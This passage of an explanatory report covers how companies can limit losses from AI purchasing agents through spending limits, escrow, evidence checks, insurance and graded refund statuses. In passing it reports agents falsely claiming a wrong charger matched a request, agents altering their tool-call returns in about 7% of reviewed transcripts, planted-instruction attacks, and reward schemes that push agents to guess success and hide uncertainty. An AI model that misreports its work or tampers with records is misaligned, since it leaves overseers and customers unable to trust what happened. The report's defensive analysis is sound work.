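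Errors that reconciliation misses can make up most of the exposure. If reconciliation finds 80% of errors within two days and the rest take 45 days to find, the exposure is 0.8 × $600 + 0.2 × $13,500 = $3,180, of which $2,700 comes from the errors found late. The formula also gives only an average. If a faulty update made every purchase wrong, the company could lose $60,000 in two days or $1.35 million in 45.

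### Spending limits and growing authority

A company that decides how much exposure it can tolerate can turn the formula into a spending limit:

daily limit = tolerated exposure / (error rate × days to detection).

A new agent's error rate is unknown, so the company should use the highest plausible rate. If auditors check n random purchases and find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. The table shows the daily limit for a tolerated exposure of $600.

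| Audited purchases, all correct | Highest plausible error rate | Limit with two-day detection | Limit with 45-day detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | $10,000 | $444 |
| 300 | 1% | $30,000 | $1,333 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | $100,000 | $4,444 |

An agent's authority also grows more slowly when evidence arrives late. Suppose the company starts with a limit of $1,000 a day and doubles it each time it learns how purchases at the current limit turned out. The limit passes $30,000 after five doublings, which take at least 10 days if detection takes two days, and at least 225 days if it takes 45. A new model version should go back to a lower limit until new audits support a higher one.

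Software outside the model should enforce the limit on what an agent may do. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) describes a demonstration of ServiceNow's AI Passport in which an agent could make refunds under $25. The software allowed an $18 refund and stopped a $40 one. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes a reserve that shrinks as the agent takes risky actions. When the reserve can't cover an action, the software substitutes a safer one, such as drafting a large refund for a person to approve.

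Overseers need limits on totals as well as on single actions. In Chen's scheme, payments up to a fixed cap use none of the reserve. With a $100 cap, an agent could make 500 wrong refunds of $80 without reducing the reserve, so a shop also needs a daily limit on total refunds.

### Four ways to limit the loss

| Approach | Works best when | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the action until the result is final | The result comes soon and nobody can undo the action | Delay and cancelled orders | Simulated orders |
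| Act now but keep the action reversible | The seller can reserve goods and accept cancellations | Money tied up in escrow | A design with no measured results |
| Verify the work before paying | Independent evidence exists before payment | Checks, and good work refused | Synthetic cases |
| Insure the loss | Losses are rare, measurable and unrelated | Premiums or locked deposits | Benchmark runs and simulations |

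In the example, errors cost an average of 60 cents per purchase. Protection that costs more than this loses money on average, though it may still be worth buying against a rare large loss. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to human review, which is worthwhile only if it prevents more expected loss than it costs. At a 1% error rate, even a $2 review that catches every error is worthwhile only for purchases above $200.

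In FinalityBench, the policy of holding until the result was final lost the least money. But holding is a poor defense against card disputes, since few shops can wait 120 days to ship. Often the company needs to hold only the step it can't undo. For example, it could reserve the goods immediately and pay after a check.

### Keeping a purchase reversible

The Agentic Settlement Protocol, a design by Mohammadkhani and colleagues, combines a reservation with *escrow*, in which a third party or a program holds the money until the seller has done its part.

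1. The seller's system reserves the goods and returns the time at which the reservation ends.
2. The buyer's agent approves a signed offer, and the money moves into escrow.
3. The seller ships. The operator of the protocol submits a signed receipt, and the escrow pays the seller.
4. If the seller can't ship, the operator returns the money. If the operator does nothing, the buyer can reclaim the money once the escrow expires.

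The seller must not ship against money that the buyer can already take back. The protocol therefore sets three deadlines:

t(ship) + M < t(escrow) ≤ t(reservation) − δ,

where M is the time needed to submit and settle the payment and δ allows for differences between clocks. If the reservation ends at 15:00:00, δ is 30 seconds and M is five minutes, the escrow can last until 14:59:30 and the seller must ship before 14:54:30.

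The proof that these deadlines work assumes that the instruction to ship and the shipment happen at the same time. If the seller's system gets the instruction one second before the deadline and takes a minute to respond, the escrow will reject the receipt as too late, even though the goods have shipped. The last instruction should therefore go out before the deadline by at least the system's longest response time.

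The protocol also protects buyers better against missing shipments than against wrong ones. For shipped orders, it suggests a challenge period of about 24 hours after the seller gets the money. A customer whose shoes arrive on day four would have to rely on the seller's own return rules.

One of its safeguards would be useful in any system with several agents. The operator counts a possible loss toward the limit when it makes an offer, before any money moves. Otherwise, a seller using $90,000 of a $100,000 limit could receive a hundred $1,000 offers at once. Each offer would pass the check, and the seller could end up at $190,000.

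### Verifying before payment

Even with escrow, someone still has to decide whether the work was right. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a standard for holding deposits, filing claims and paying compensation, but leaves risk models to others. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) describes a protocol for making the decision that such a standard needs.

Before the work starts, the parties sign a statement of what the agent must achieve and the weakest evidence they will accept. RAILS sorts evidence into six classes. From weakest to strongest, they are the agent's own report, a report the agent has signed, a witness's statement or an outside system's receipt (neither outranks the other), a record from protected hardware, and a mathematical proof. Several verifiers then judge the work, and each must list the evidence it used. The protocol ignores a verdict if any of that evidence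 falls below the agreed minimum.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to buy a 100-watt laptop charger for at most $60. It buys a 65-watt model for $45 from an approved shop and reports that the charger matches the request. The payment is valid and the shop delivers what the agent ordered, so a chargeback would probably fail. A language model that reads the agent's report approves the purchase, but its approval doesn't count. The purchase fails the check because the product specification lists 65 watts. The check can catch this error only if somebody wrote "100 watts" into the agreement.

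In the paper's test, nine language models judged completion reports that came without independent evidence. They approved between 0% and 96.7% of the defective work, while RAILS approved none because it gave no verdict. In 30 pairs of reports, the text was identical for the good and the defective work, so no reader could have told them apart.

Two of the paper's other figures depend heavily on its assumptions. With stricter evidence for larger sums, RAILS cleared 40.7% of cases while requiring strong evidence for 99.9% of the money. The simulated values ran from $1 to $100,000, with an equal share of cases in each tenfold range, such as $1 to $10 or $10 to $100. About 40% of such cases fall below $100, and they contain 0.1% of the money, so requiring strong evidence only from $100 up would give nearly the same result. If every purchase cost $60, that rule would let all of them through on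 weak evidence.

The paper also estimates that a permissive judge would let through about $8,700 of losses per 10,000 payments (10,000 × 0.5% defective × 86.7% approved × an assumed $200 loss). That is 87 cents per payment, so RAILS saves money at that error rate only if its checks, delays and wrongly refused work cost less than that.

### Insuring what remains

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring an agent's provider to put money behind specific promises, such as "the agent pays only approved merchants".

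1. The provider registers a rule that a program can check and a fixed payout, and deposits a reserve.
2. Software in the harness records each tool call and sends the user signed hashes of the record.
3. A user who finds a violation files a claim and posts a bond.
4. The provider has three days to send the full record to an independent verifier.
5. If the rule was broken, or the record is missing or doesn't match the hashes, the user receives the payout. Otherwise the provider keeps the bond.

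Hua and colleagues tested the rules on three benchmarks, first with the records the agents normally produced and then with added records of matters such as customer consent.

| Test | Runs with violations | Detected with normal records | Detected with added records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks through planted instructions | 427 | 93% | Not tested |
| Customer service | 274 | 18% | 60% |
| Office tasks | 8 | 38% | 38% |
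| **All** | **709** | **63.6%** | **79.8%** |

The overall rates mostly reflect the planted attacks. Customer service is closer to a shoe shop's work, and there the rules missed two in five violations even with added records.

False alarms would be a problem if violations were rare. The rules wrongly flagged 6.7% of runs without a violation. If 1% of runs contained a violation and users challenged every flagged run, 10,000 runs would lead to about 64 justified claims and 663 unjustified ones. The customer-service tests had one false alarm in 53 runs, but that is a small sample.

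*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes repairing the damage first, for example by restoring deleted data, and paying only for the harm that remains. It reports that its system, Recourse, roughly halves uncompensated harm. In one simulation, this harm fell from 5,000 to 2,470 units. Compensation accounted for only 1,198 units of the 2,530-unit reduction, and the other 1,332 came from letting fewer harmful actions run. An escrow account under one company's control did equally well. When nobody challenged inflated claims, losses rose fivefold.

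Insurance works poorly when many losses share a cause. Suppose purchases normally lose an average of 60 cents, but there is a 1% chance that a faulty model update raises this to $30. By a formula from Xu and colleagues, the standard deviation of the average loss can't fall below

√(0.01 × 0.99) × ($30 − $0.60) = $2.93,

however many purchases the insurer covers. The expected loss is only 89 cents. In Recourse, a deposit of ten times the maximum payout covered eight simultaneous failures but not sixteen.

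A company may already have some insurance for agent risk without knowing how far it extends. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), most agent risk falls under existing cyber and liability policies that don't mention it and aren't priced for it.

### What to do with a discrepancy

Suppose the shoe shop's agent recorded a $60 refund to Khan, and the bank statement still doesn't show it after the usual waiting time. The shop should take these steps in order.

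1. **Stop repeats.** Block retries for this return. If several refunds have the same problem, pause all refunds that use the same tool.
2. **Establish the true state.** Ask the bank what happened to the transfer, and save the tool's response before anything overwrites it.
3. **Repair the harm.** Once the first transfer has failed for good, pay Khan, cover any fees the error caused, and explain the delay.
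4. **Assign the cause.** Compare the agent's report with the response it received.

The customer shouldn't have to wait for the fourth step. If the second step takes a long time, the shop could pay a small sum anyway. With a 20% chance that the first transfer still arrives, paying Khan again has an expected cost of $12.

Public documents about agents describe how to record an action much more often than how to recover from one. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 research papers and technical or policy documents and found clear descriptions of activity records in 37, of recovery in two, and of a way to challenge an action in one. Companies may have procedures they don't publish.

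The saved response should come from a log that the agent can't change. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR into an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. Agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

### Mistaken and unsupported reports

Overseers should repair the tool when a report is mistaken. The agent is at fault if its report is unsupported or if it skipped a second check that its instructions required.

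Punishing both kinds of report alike, according to whether they turn out false, can teach an agent to hide uncertainty. Suppose training gives an agent 1 point for a true "refunded", deducts 5 for a false one, and gives 0 for "not confirmed". If 90% of refunds go through despite a timeout, writing "refunded" after a timeout earns an average of

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points.

The agent does better by guessing than by admitting that it doesn't know. If "not confirmed" also counts as a failed task, it has even more reason to guess.

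A larger deduction could stop the guessing, but too large a deduction would also discourage justified reports. If a "success" response is wrong 1% of the time, a deduction above 99 points makes "not confirmed" the better answer even after a clear success. Any deduction between 9 and 99 points would work here, but the range differs between tools, and the shop rarely knows it. It is simpler to penalize every claim that the response didn't support, even if the claim is true, and not to penalize false claims that the response did support.

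### When the records are silent

When no record shows what happened, someone still has to bear the loss, and the proposals differ on who. Verifiable agent insurance makes the provider pay. RAILS releases no payment, so the party waiting for money bears the uncertainty. The Agentic Settlement Protocol lets the buyer reclaim the money, but if the operator's delay caused the payment to fail, the operator must pay a seller who shipped on time.

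When a record is missing, the loss should usually fall on whoever could most easily have kept it, because they can prevent it from happening again. In the shoe shop example, that is the shop, since customers can't inspect its payment account. This rule should apply only after the record is due. Otherwise, a two-day bank delay would count as proof that a refund was never sent.

Such a rule also encourages speculative claims. If a provider fails to produce its records in 5% of cases and the payout is $100, a user with no real complaint gains an average of $5 per claim (5% × $100), before counting the bond. Because the user loses the bond in the other 95% of cases, it outweighs that gain only if it is above $5.26 ($5 / 0.95).

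A person or company has to answer for the agent, whatever the records show. Neely reports that an Australian parliamentary committee recommended in November 2026 that the law be able to hold people or companies accountable for tasks they give to agents. A company may recover little from its AI provider. According to Hua and colleagues, OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms from 2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under that cap, a company that pays $200 a month could recover at most $2,400 of a $13,500 loss.

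### Replacing "done" with a graded status

An agent that can report only "done" or "failed" cannot accurately describe a refund that is still on its way. The shop could use these statuses for its $80 refund.

| Status | Evidence required | Message to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The payment service accepted the request | "We have requested your refund." |
| Confirmed | The payment account shows exactly one $80 refund for this return | "Your refund is on its way and should arrive within ten business days." |
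| Final | The 30 days in which the refund could fail have passed without a failure | "Your refund is complete." |
| Not confirmed | The response is missing or contradictory | "We are checking your refund and will write again tomorrow." |
| Failed | The payment account shows that the refund failed for good | "Your refund failed, and we are arranging another payment." |

Ordinary software should set the status from the evidence, and the agent should write a message that matches this status. Each report should name the source, the time of the last check and the date of the next one. A later dispute should get its own entry and should not change the status.

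The shop has to define "final" for each kind of action. In an example from the RAILS paper, a decision can become final after a 24-hour appeal period, long before the deadline for disputing a card payment.

Graded statuses also make the exposure easier to calculate, because the shop can measure how often each status later proves wrong. Suppose 2% of the money marked "submitted" and 0.2% of the money marked "confirmed" never reaches the customer. With $40,000 submitted and $60,000 confirmed, the shop should expect $800 + $120 = $920 of refunds to fail. If everything were marked "done", the shop would have to apply one average rate to the whole $100,000, and its estimate would be wrong whenever the mix of submitted and confirmed refunds changed.
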